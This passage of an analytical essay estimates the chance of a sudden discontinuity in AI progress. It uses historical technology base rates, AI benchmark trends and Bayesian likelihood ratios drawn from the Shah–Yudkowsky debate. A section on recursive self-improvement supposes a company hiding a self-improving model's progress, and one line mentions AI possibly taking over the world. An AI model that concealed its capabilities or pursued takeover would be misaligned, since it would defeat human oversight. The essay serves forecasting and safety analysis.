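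The model probably exaggerates the effect, because no real technology is completely immune and a less rigid division would make one jump weaker evidence. With a W of 770 years, for instance, one jump raises the ten-year estimate only to 2.3%. The hazard of 1/88 is also doubtful, since the average wait behind it mostly reflects the length of time since 1750. At that hazard, about eight of Sempere's 11 waiting times should have fallen in the first half of their range, but only five did. Five or fewer would occur about 6% of the time, which is mild evidence against the model. The 10.7% is best treated as an upper estimate of the ten-year chance after one past jump.

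### Chess, image recognition and Go

Chess has the longest good record in AI. Alan Turing published a program that could play a full game in 1951, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses yearly ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. In this analysis, the most noticeable jump between 1984 and 2018 came in 2008 and equaled only four years of progress, slightly less than the group's other figure of just over five years.

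Even those four years came partly from a change in the test. The association moved some programs to a much faster computer at about the same time as a new version of the program Rybka took the lead, and the average program on the list gained 120 points. Other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also showed a large jump for Rybka, but it was roughly 120 points smaller.

Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) reports two objections to an argument from the steady rise of chess ratings. The first is that equal gains in rating mean exponential gains in quality. That may be true, but it doesn't change the size of a jump measured in years, because a straight line in ratings and an exponential in quality describe the same history. The second is that the ratings graph left out AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese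 game shogi.

Some people have argued that AlphaZero was a jump in the ability to play several games with one system. AI Impacts had not investigated this, but doubted that anyone had put much effort into that ability before. If nobody had, the case resembles a zero-to-one jump on a narrow metric. AI Impacts also thought that one jump among many AI trends would not raise expectations of future jumps much. It would have changed its mind if recent progress had included a substantial discontinuity on a measure that people were already working to improve.

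AlexNet meets the second half of that condition, since teams were competing to label images correctly. In 2010 and 2011 every team got at least 25% of the images wrong, and in 2012 AlexNet got only 16.4% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of the trend in the error rate, four years ahead using the logarithm of the error rate, and six using its reciprocal. All three figures depend on a trend of just two years, so AlexNet is weak evidence in either direction.

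Go is the strongest candidate for a real jump. DeepMind's AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs and beat the European champion by five games to none. The president of the British Go Association called the victory a "large, sudden jump in strength" (quoted in Brundage, *AlphaGo and AI Progress*). Some observers thought AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend. But earlier Go programs mostly came from small teams with little hardware, and AlphaGo might have been only a few years ahead of a trend that accounted for DeepMind's much greater effort. Go is not among AI Impacts' 38 trends.

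### GPT-3 and jumps in spending

Sempere ended his 2020 survey by adjusting his general figures to fit AI. He raised the chance of ever having a large robust discontinuity from 10% to 30%, and the yearly rate from 1% to 2%. Together, these changes raise the chance of one within a decade from about 1% to about 5%. A possible reason he gave was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, "was maybe a discontinuity for language models". He said he had not made the adjustment in a principled way.

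Shah thought GPT-3 was close to a perfect example of continuous progress. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that language models improve predictably as they get larger, and the bigger model they built to test this pattern followed it. Another commenter objected that a correct prediction by the developers does not settle the matter, and that one should look at how far and how soon GPT-3 lowered the best perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The objection is right by the definition of a jump, because a result can be far above the trend even if a company planned it years ahead.

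Sempere replied that OpenAI had spent more money and built a much larger model sooner than he would have expected. Model size gives a rough measure of the jump. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, in 2019. Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion a year later, and GPT-3 had 175 billion about four months after that. If the record was growing elevenfold a year, GPT-3 added nearly a year's growth in four months, so it arrived seven or eight months early. As another commenter pointed out, it could still have been a larger jump in some ability, such as writing code, but a ten-year jump seems unlikely.

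They then disagreed about whether a jump in spending should count. Shah wanted to keep such jumps separate from jumps in technology, because a forecaster can check whether spending is likely to jump again. He estimated that an American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about a trillion dollars, ten thousand times as much as the largest AI projects of the time. Even that increase would have equaled slightly less than four years of growth at the rate AI computing was then growing.

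The counterargument was that several of AI Impacts' historical jumps came from sudden investment. These jumps belong in the base rate because a jump can have the same consequences whatever caused it. But Shah's distinction is useful for judging whether a field's earlier jump makes another more likely. A jump caused by spending is evidence that spending can jump, and that evidence becomes much weaker once budgets are too large to multiply again. AI has had at least one episode of this sort. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two later versions of AlphaGo, used so much computing power that a trend line fits the record-setting systems much better without them.

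### Bends in 2025 and 2026

The newest measurements mostly show AI progress speeding up, with no single step far above the trend. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then the pace has been steady. The best score was 162 in April 2026 and 167 in September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the record. On a trend of 14 points a year, it would have reached about 168.

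METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reported that this length had doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* tests whether the change is real by fitting the data with one slope and with two. Two slopes do better on a criterion that penalises the more complicated model. The analysis also repeats the comparison thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the points each time. It does not rule out that the change is an artefact of METR's methods. Epoch's index cannot settle that, because its oldest record-setting model is GPT-4, from 2023.

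A year after the doubling time falls from 196 days to 89, the newest systems are about 14 months ahead of the slower trend, even if no single release was a jump.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that recent systems were above the earlier trend on its hacking tasks. This could be a sudden jump or the start of a steeper trend, and only results from later systems can show which. A steeper trend seems more likely, given what happened on the other two measures, and the systems are unlikely to be close to ten years ahead of the earlier trend. If ability doubled every four months, a system four times as capable as predicted would be only eight months ahead.

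ARC-AGI-3 looks most like a jump. It is a test made of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5% for the leading AI systems at its release in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup in September. (Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a setup that included memory features designed by OpenAI, but that compares two setups, not two dates.)

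The size of the July result can't be expressed in years, because the scores had started near zero and there was no earlier rate to compare it with. By September there was an earlier rate, about 7.4 points a month. At that rate, Astra's gain of 32.5 points would have taken 4.4 months, but it took about 1.4, so it came three months early. Opus 5's result could have been a jump on some broader measure of the same ability, but Epoch's index rose steadily and shows no sign of one.

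### Ten years in a fast field

None of these AI measures has shown a jump of more than ten years. But that is weaker evidence of smooth progress than it sounds, because the formula divides each gain by the earlier rate. The faster a field has been moving, the larger the gain it needs:

| Measure | Earlier rate of progress | Gain needed to be ten years early |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed record before 1956 | 16 miles per hour a year | 160 miles per hour |
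| Epoch's Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | 140 points |
| METR's task length | Doubling every 196 days | About 400,000 times |
| Size of the largest language model, 2019–2020 | 11 times a year | About 35 billion times |

The British jet that set the airspeed record in 1956 beat the old record by 310 miles per hour, a jump equal to 19 years of progress at the previous rate. A ten-year jump on Epoch's index would be more than three times the entire gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. On METR's measure, if one system could do one-hour tasks, a ten-year jump would mean the next could do tasks that take a person about two centuries of full-time work.

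Many tests could not record a ten-year jump even if one happened. If a system had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 the day after Opus 5's result, it would have been only nine months early. Similarly, METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The lack of a ten-year jump in AI's recent record should therefore lower the estimate by less than the two-type model suggests, because that model assumes a jump would have been visible.

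As of September 2026, AlphaGo is the main reason to think AI might already have had a big jump. Under the two-type model, a forecaster who sees a one in five chance that AI has had one would estimate about a 3% chance of another in the next decade. The estimate would be lower if technologies are more alike than the model assumes.

Smaller jumps may matter more in a field moving this fast. A system one year ahead of Epoch's trend would be 14 points above it, nearly as much as the 17-point gap between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra. Companies and governments would have one less year to prepare, but AI Impacts would not count the jump because its threshold is ten years. Its base rates therefore don't measure how often a technology gets one year ahead of its trend, which is almost certainly much more common than getting ten years ahead.

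## How should the particulars of a stage change the estimate?

The estimates so far leave out almost everything people know about AI. Suppose a forecaster starts at 2.7%, the chance of a big jump in a stage that holds a tenth of a technology's exposure. The forecaster can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to adjust that figure for evidence about AI. Evidence that AGI needs a scientific breakthrough might raise it, and evidence that researchers have already tried the easy ideas might lower it.

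### Working in odds

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common a feature is at stages that jumped as at stages that did not. A chance of 2.7% means odds of 0.027 ÷ 0.973, or about 0.028. If some feature of the AGI stage has a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds triple to about 0.083. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.083 ÷ 1.083, or 7.7%.

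Counting stages gives the same answer. Suppose 27 of 1,000 stages contain a big jump. The feature appears at 18 of those 27 (67%) and at 216 of the other 973 (22%), so its likelihood ratio is 3. Of the 234 stages with the feature, 18 (7.7%) contain a big jump.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 2.7% (big jump in a tenth of the exposure) | Starting from 4% (large robust jump across a given level) |
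|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 4% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 11% |
| 10 | 22% | 29% |
| 36 | 50% | 60% |

Moving from 2.7% to an even chance of a jump at AGI therefore takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 36, which is high for a single feature. Even if every jump in history had the feature, it could appear at no more than one in 36 of the stages that did not jump. A feature that appears at half of those stages has a ratio of at most 2.

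A particular should raise the estimate only if it is more common at stages with a jump than at stages without one. A good explanation of how it might cause a jump is not enough, because the same explanation may fit hundreds of stages that had no jump.

### Counting the same evidence twice

One popular argument starts from how cheaply people can copy software. Developing the first AGI would take enormous effort, but its owner could then run a huge number of copies, so the amount of intelligence in the world might leap. AI Impacts replies that almost every product takes far more effort to develop than to reproduce. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. A feature that nearly all technologies share has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and whatever effect it has is already in the base rate. Raising the estimate because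 of it would count it twice. (Cheap copying could still make a jump with some other cause more serious.)

The starting figure can also cause double counting. A forecaster who starts from the 6% rate for the beginning of a technology counts newness twice if they then raise the estimate because AGI would be new. Someone who measured exposure in research effort has already given the AGI stage a large share of it, so raising the estimate because companies spend so much on AI counts that effort twice.

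Arguments can overlap too. Two independent features with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 9, which raises the chance of a jump from 2.7% to 20%. But suppose that, of the 234 stages with the first feature in the earlier count, a second feature appears at 12 of the 18 that jumped and 108 of the 216 that didn't. The second feature's ratio, given the first, is then only 1.33, and the chance of a jump with both is 12 in 120, or 10%. Arguments about AGI often overlap in this way. "Intelligence depends on one simple idea", "AGI will need a new principle" and "something clicked in human evolution" are largely different ways to claim that general ability arrives all at once.

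### Heavy research effort and a mature field

Shah gave the age of AI as a reason for an estimate below 5%. The field was about 60 years old, a lot of effort was going into powerful systems, and more effort means researchers have already found more of the easy improvements. Christiano made a similar argument from incentives. Many people work on things that are obviously valuable, and most progress is gradual in fields with many people and a lot of money.

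Shah thought printing fitted this pattern. When the press arrived, Europeans seem to have been producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year with about 25,000 person-years of labour. Very little of that labour went into finding a better way to produce them, which is partly why a jump was available.

But heavy effort did not prevent jumps in nuclear weapons or spaceflight, as Shah acknowledged. Effort uses up the easy ideas, so each further year of work is less likely to produce a jump, but it also adds years of work. A commenter on the 2021 debate noted that some parts of AI are more mature than others. Methods for learning from labelled examples were then far more developed than methods for learning to act in the world, so a small group could still make a large advance in the latter. If AGI depended on that advance, the age of the field as a whole did not matter.

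Nobody has measured how much effort went into stages that didn't jump, so we have to judge the ratio. The lowest plausible ratio seems to be about a half, because many of the best-known jumps came from huge state projects. A ratio of a half would lower the estimate from 2.7% to 1.4%.

### A new physical or algorithmic principle

This feature has the best historical support. By a rough count, six of the ten events behind the large robust discontinuities beat a record set using a different principle: nuclear weapons, the two telegraph cables, the transatlantic flight, the intercontinental missile and the ceramic superconductor. The second cable is a doubtful case because it used the same principle as the first. The other four, the pyramid, the *Great Eastern*, the bridge and the Paris Gun, were mostly larger versions of things people already knew how to build.

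If half of all jumps came with a new principle, and so did one in ten of the stages without a jump, the likelihood ratio is 5. A forecaster who knew that AGI would depend on a new principle should then raise the estimate from 2.7% to 12%. One who knew that it would not should lower the estimate to 1.5%, because the ratio for the absence of a new principle is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 0.56.

Nobody knows which of these is true of AGI, so the forecaster has to average them, weighting each by its probability. If the chance that AGI needs a new principle is 50%, the estimate is 6.9%. If the chance is 20%, the estimate is 3.7%. If it is 11%, which is how often a new principle appears at stages in general, the estimate stays at 2.7%. So an argument that AGI might need a new principle raises the estimate only if AGI is more likely to need one than the average stage.

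Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how the particulars of a stage should change the estimate. Shah agreed that "entirely new physics" was a good reason to expect more from nuclear weapons than from ordinary bombs. But he saw no reason to think a human brain was a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network. He understood Yudkowsky to think general intelligence was something else entirely.

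The share of stages without a jump that involved a new principle could easily be higher than one in ten. Christiano pointed out that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, as solar power, digital computers and self-driving cars did. In an important field, people notice the new approach and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one, so they can watch the two curves approach each other. The change then appears in the record as a bend, or not at all. If the share is a quarter, the ratio falls to 2.

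It may matter whether a new principle comes with a theory that lets designers predict what a design will do. Another commenter on the debate contrasted nuclear weapons with steam. The designers of the atomic bomb could calculate what a design would do before they built it. Thomas Savery invented the first commercial steam engine in 1698, but engineers improved their engines mostly by trial and error until 1824, when Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of how efficient such an engine could be. AI research looks more like steam so far, since researchers often build systems first and try to explain them afterwards.

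### One simple key idea

If intelligence depends on a single idea, somebody might discover it in one step and gain a great deal at once. AI Impacts lists several reasons people believe intelligence does depend on one idea. For example, evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, and the mental moves needed for Go might be nearly all that many other intellectual tasks require.

If researchers don't yet have the idea, finding it might cause a jump. If the idea is deep learning, which they already have, then most of the remaining work is adding computing power and making adjustments, and that normally produces steady progress.

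People have also invented many simple things without causing jumps, so the base rate already accounts for simplicity alone. AI Impacts said it would find the argument compelling given strong reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Neither the survey of 38 trends nor Sempere's list recorded how simple each invention was, so there is no count from which to estimate a ratio.

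That leaves human evolution as the main evidence. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet only humans build spacecraft. In the 2021 debate, as summarised by Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds work on AI risk, one side held that evolution had happened to produce the core of general reasoning. The other side held that human brains merely became good enough for culture to accumulate, and that this accumulated culture made spacecraft possible.

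AI Impacts adds that evolution was not selecting for what humans now excel at. Chimpanzees had little to gain from being able to do physics, so evolution could leave large, easy improvements unused for millions of years. An AI company that could make its systems much more useful with a simple change would not wait so long. The reply seems right about easy improvements that developers know how to look for, but it applies less to ideas that nobody has had.

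Yudkowsky offered a different kind of evidence that abilities increase in large jumps. Steve Jobs could not find anyone 90% as good as himself to take over Apple, despite having billions of people to choose from and being able to offer almost any salary. Yudkowsky argued that if the best humans have no close rivals, the best AI project may not have any either. Carl Shulman, another participant, answered that Jobs was extreme on several traits at once, and that known distributions of ability and wealth already predict such people. Similar data suggested to him that the leader in a new technology is usually a few months to a few years ahead. A lead of that size can decide who wins a market, but it is shorter than the ten years that count as a discontinuity.

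### Payoff thresholds

Steady technical progress can have sudden consequences if little happens below some level and a great deal happens above it, as with the Atlantic crossings. But the earlier reply still applies, because AI should overtake people gradually, at different tasks at different times.

AI Impacts considers the case where a machine must replace a person completely. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough for every situation, it might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars appear. The usual answer is that people can use the machine's strengths before then, as drivers already do when a computer picks their route. But this doesn't work for every strength. For example, a human driver can't use the fast reactions of a computer that drives badly.

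So the ratio depends on how much of AI's value comes only with complete replacement. It might be 2 or 3 for a task such as driving with nobody in the car, but it is probably nearer 1 for general ability, since people already use AI for parts of many jobs. A forecaster who started from the estimate that pooled seven named thresholds with the general rate (about 4.7%) should not adjust for thresholds again.

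### AI that improves AI

AI researchers now use AI in their research, which could make each improvement arrive sooner than the last. AI Impacts argued that such feedback loops are common and rarely become fast enough to dominate everything else. Better computers, for instance, have long helped engineers design better computers. AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models of the loop pointed to very fast growth.

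*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents one such model. Two researchers who helped to write it explained in a METR note (2026) that they wanted to know whether to expect AI progress to accelerate. The model depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose that AI systems that are 1% better make research 0.6% more productive, and research that is 1% more productive makes the next systems 0.5% better. One trip around the loop turns a 1% improvement into a further 0.3% (0.6 × 0.5), the next trip adds 0.09%, and the total settles at about 1.4%. If the product of the elasticities were 1.2 instead of 0.3, each trip would add more than the one before, and progress would keep accelerating.

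Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow from broad ability, because systems might get better at AI research benchmarks without improving at most other valuable work. A loop confined to AI research would not by itself raise a system's general ability past human level.

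*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the tipping point with a reproduction number, like the one used for diseases. Above 1, improvements build on one another across development cycles. The number depends on how strong the feedback is relative to how quickly further progress gets harder, so it need not pass 1 at any particular level of ability, and it could pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up. Someone who expects a jump at human level because self-improvement begins there therefore needs a separate reason to think it begins there. Christiano argued in 2021 that even GPT-3 could in principle improve itself after a few years of engineering, but incredibly slowly. He thought the threshold that mattered was whether AI could improve faster than the rest of civilisation.

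There is plenty of evidence that AI companies use AI in their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people there went from pasting short snippets from a chatbot to using agents that write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files. Willison (2026), a software developer's weblog, reproduces a chart from OpenAI of the dollar value of the AI that the median researcher there used each day. It rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to around $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. But these figures don't measure how much faster the research goes, and both accounts come from companies with products to sell.

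More direct tests have had less dramatic results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 82 improvements, contestants had made the training 33 times as fast, an average of a little over 4% per improvement. Each 1% took people roughly 16 hours of work, although METR called that figure very uncertain. METR then gave six AI models the best version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve it, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several well-known researchers have observed that agents so far pick only the low-hanging ones. Such agents speed up the easy part of the work but leave the rest to people.

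Even a strong loop would mostly produce a bend in the trend. With a product of 1.2, each trip adds only 20% more than the trip before. The bend could look like a jump from outside if a company kept its systems secret while the loop ran. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July began when OpenAI's staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they had it for little more than a month before the release, too short a time to hide ten years of progress at anything like recent rates.

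The loop could also make a true jump more likely by adding research. If AI doubled the amount of useful research in the stage, and each unit of research kept the same chance of causing a jump, the estimate would rise from 2.7% to 5.3%. Tripling the research would raise it to 7.9%. A forecaster would use this adjustment instead of a likelihood ratio for the loop, not in addition to it. The adjusted estimate may well be too high, since AI that picks the easy ideas adds the kind of research least likely to cause a jump.

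In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere noted that one might apply his rates only while humans do the research. That limit is fair for all the historical figures, because human researchers made every jump in them. The more of the research AI takes over, the less useful those records are for predicting what happens next.

### No visible cause, and a very large jump

One of Shah's two other reasons for going below 5% was that he could not point to anything that seemed likely to cause a jump in AI, whereas he thought people could have predicted some of the historical jumps, especially nuclear weapons and spaceflight. Suppose people could have seen the cause of half of all jumps in advance, and 5% of stages without a jump had an equally promising cause. Then the lack of a visible cause is 0.53 times as likely at a stage with a jump as at a stage without one (0.5 ÷ 0.95), which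 lowers the estimate from 2.7% to 1.4%.

Shah admitted that he might be judging with hindsight. If people could have foreseen only one cause in five, the ratio is 0.84 and the estimate hardly changes. He was also writing in 2021, and forecasters can now point to AI that does AI research, though that seems more likely to cause a bend than a jump. His reason also overlaps heavily with the lack of a new principle, because new physics made the jump in explosives predictable. Anyone who has already lowered the estimate for one of these reasons has little or no reason to lower it again for the other.

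His remaining reason was that the jump being debated was extreme, comparable to the first bomb able to destroy a city also destroying the Earth. He thought this was far larger than anything on Sempere's list, and larger jumps need lower starting probabilities. He gave more weight to milder sudden changes, such as the world economy doubling in one year before it had ever doubled in four years.

The survey of 38 trends supports Shah only in part, because it found that jumps become rarer with size, but slowly. Of its 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 were worth at least a hundred, so raising the threshold tenfold removed a little over half of them. However, "destroys the Earth" describes a consequence and can't be expressed in years of progress. To estimate it, the forecaster has to multiply the chance of a jump by the chance that a jump would have that consequence. If one jump in ten would,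 2.7% becomes 0.27%. But Shah also said that AI matters more than most technologies, so a jump of ordinary size might have a far greater effect.

Together, his reasons would have put his estimate far below 5%, but he did not go that low because he might be wrong. For example, if his own reasoning gave 1% and a view like Yudkowsky's gave 40%, weighting them at 90% and 10% would produce an average of 4.9%. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) also allowed for being wrong. She found none of the arguments she had collected for a jump at AGI very compelling, but she suspected that she was missing something because many people who had thought about the subject disagreed with her.

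A forecaster could defend a combined ratio anywhere from about a half to 3. A low ratio is justified by the maturity of the field and the lack of a visible cause for a jump. A high ratio is justified by a fair chance that AGI needs a new principle or that AI adds a great deal of research. Multiplying the starting odds by this range changes an estimate of 2.7% to between 1.4% and 7.7%, and an estimate of 4% to between 2% and 11%. A forecaster who chooses a ratio outside this range probably has a strong view about how intelligence works.

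Sempere made a larger adjustment without writing down a ratio. His move from 10% to 30% for AI's whole history amounts to a ratio of 3.9. With the doubled yearly rate, the ratio for a single decade is about 6, and the possibility that GPT-3 was a jump is too weak to justify a ratio that large. He did say he was drawing on his experience as a forecaster and might change the figures a good deal with more thought. Forecasters can have good instincts they can't put into words, but turning an instinct into a ratio afterwards lets other people see how much it changes the estimate.

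### Bookshops, superbombs and skeletons

Bensinger uses his comparison with a bookshop to argue that someone who knows they are building a new kind of mind should drop the base rate for technologies altogether, not just change the size of a ratio.

Bayes' rule applies to the bookshop example. If five of 1,000 shops are bookshops, and three of those five are the only shops with the book you want, a random shop has a 0.3% chance of having it. All three shops with the book are bookshops, but only two of the 997 without it are, so learning that you are in a bookshop has a likelihood ratio of nearly 500 and raises the chance to 60%. Bensinger is right that nobody in the shop needs to think about the 0.3%. The example shows that a particular can overwhelm a base rate, but it does so because we know what bookshops sell, and his argument requires some similar knowledge of AGI.

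In Bensinger's other example, an alien visits in 1800 and reveals that totally new physics will one day let people build a superbomb that can destroy a city. He said you can learn almost nothing from the history of ships and buildings about how powerful that bomb will be, or whether it could ignite the atmosphere, because the answers depend on the physics. He thought the same about AGI, since physics doesn't depend on what people find impressive.

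This example establishes more than the bookshop does. If a new mechanism has nothing in common with the old ones, past trends are a poor guide to its strength, and not understanding the mechanism is no reason to be confident that its effect will be small. Shah largely agreed. He would start with a chance of about 5% for the superbomb and move away from that on hearing about new physics, though he would not discard history entirely. The example does not show whether AGI works by a new mechanism. Bensinger accepted that it might not, and that facts about computer science or human thought could show that AGI is a larger version of current systems. He objected to people who put the chance of a world like Yudkowsky's as low as 5% when their only reason was that AI is a competitive field, but not to someone who put it at 25%.

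Some commenters on the debate doubted that people in 1800 were as helpless as the example assumes. People then knew that meteors and volcanoes release enormous energy without setting off a reaction that consumes the planet, which is some evidence that a bomb would not either. Another commenter replied that everything observed by 1800 was also consistent with a world where nuclear weapons do ignite the air. The two points are compatible, because evidence can make something less likely without ruling it out.

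Shah answered Bensinger with an example. Suppose a random sentence generator produces the claim that Alice, a real person in the United States, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. If you know nothing else about her, your estimate should be below 10%. Hearing that she loves Halloween should raise it a little, hearing that she runs a haunted house every year should raise it a lot, and seeing the skeleton should make you nearly certain. (Her love of Halloween adds almost nothing once you know about the haunted house, which is another case of overlapping evidence.) It would be strange to refuse to make the first estimate just because other people's homes have no influence on Alice's.

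The skeleton example shows that a base rate is a reasonable starting point even when the truth depends entirely on facts about one case, but it doesn't show what the final estimate should be. Shah thought he knew of no fact about AI comparable to the haunted house, while Bensinger thought the existence of human intelligence was such a fact.

Karnofsky's worry about start-ups, mentioned earlier, is about how common convincing stories are. Peter Thiel, a very successful investor, has backed many companies that promised to transform some part of the physical world. Karnofsky did not think any had come close, though some had made money by doing something far less exciting. If 90% of technologies on the verge of a jump come with a convincing story, and so do 30% of the others, such a story has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises an estimate of 2.7% to 7.7%. The start-ups therefore limit how much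 a plausible mechanism can add to the estimate, unless the mechanism has been tested. Karnofsky made an exception for the claim that AI might take over the world, because he thought he had reasons for it that did not apply to start-ups.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who took part in the debate, thought that Bensinger was underrating history. It can help even if AGI has little in common with older technologies, because it is also a record of the people who develop and predict them. He listed three uses:

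- **Similarities between fields.** Ngo found Bensinger's case against these fairly convincing, but thought that some deep similarities might exist, perhaps from the laws of statistics.
- **Human effort and insight.** If great leaps of insight are rare, then researchers are more likely to reach AGI by a path that doesn't need one.
- **Human errors of prediction.** If people usually exaggerate how different a new technology will be, they may be doing so with AGI.

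Bensinger replied that you can't infer how powerful a bomb is from effort or bias. He seems right about a bomb's yield. But the chance of a jump also depends on how people reach a technology, and a path made of many small insights gives them more opportunities to build something slightly worse first. Ngo's second use therefore supports a lower estimate, even though we can't use it to predict how capable the first AGI would be.

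### Who chooses the comparison?

Yudkowsky had been making a more general complaint for years. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes students who expected to finish their homework about ten days before the deadline and actually finished one day before. It is easy to predict when such a student will finish next time, and the student's reasons for expecting a different result deserve little weight. The next case resembles the past cases as closely as they resemble each other, like another ball drawn from the same barrel.

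Yudkowsky did not think that AI was like this. The economist Robin Hanson had compared it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and predicted that the economy would double every week or two. Someone else compared it with prophecies of a new world, which had never come true. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare AI that improves itself with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, both of which changed everything. He called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each player picks the comparison that gives the answer he already believes.

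The complaint is fair, and it applies equally to his own choice. A class of two cases, both picked for being dramatic, has the same hindsight problem as a list of famous turning points. Hanson replied in the comments that he had never meant to stop the discussion, and that the real issue was which abstractions had proved reliable before. That is a better standard than resemblance, since almost anything resembles AGI in some way.

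In 2021 Yudkowsky added that his opponents expected gradual progress in AI but accepted that Steve Jobs had no near equal, and that he couldn't tell what rule they used to decide when to be gradualists. Christiano answered that he expected the future of technology to be like its past. He also asked how Yudkowsky avoided being surprised every year by ordinary progress in batteries, solar panels and microscopes. Anyone who predicts that progress correctly must be using something like a base rate, so they need a reason to stop using it for AGI.

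Yudkowsky's barrel test might not exclude even AGI, because the technologies in the base rate include pyramids, condoms and radar, which differ from one another about as much as AGI differs from any of them. But such a varied set gives only an imprecise estimate for any one kind of technology.
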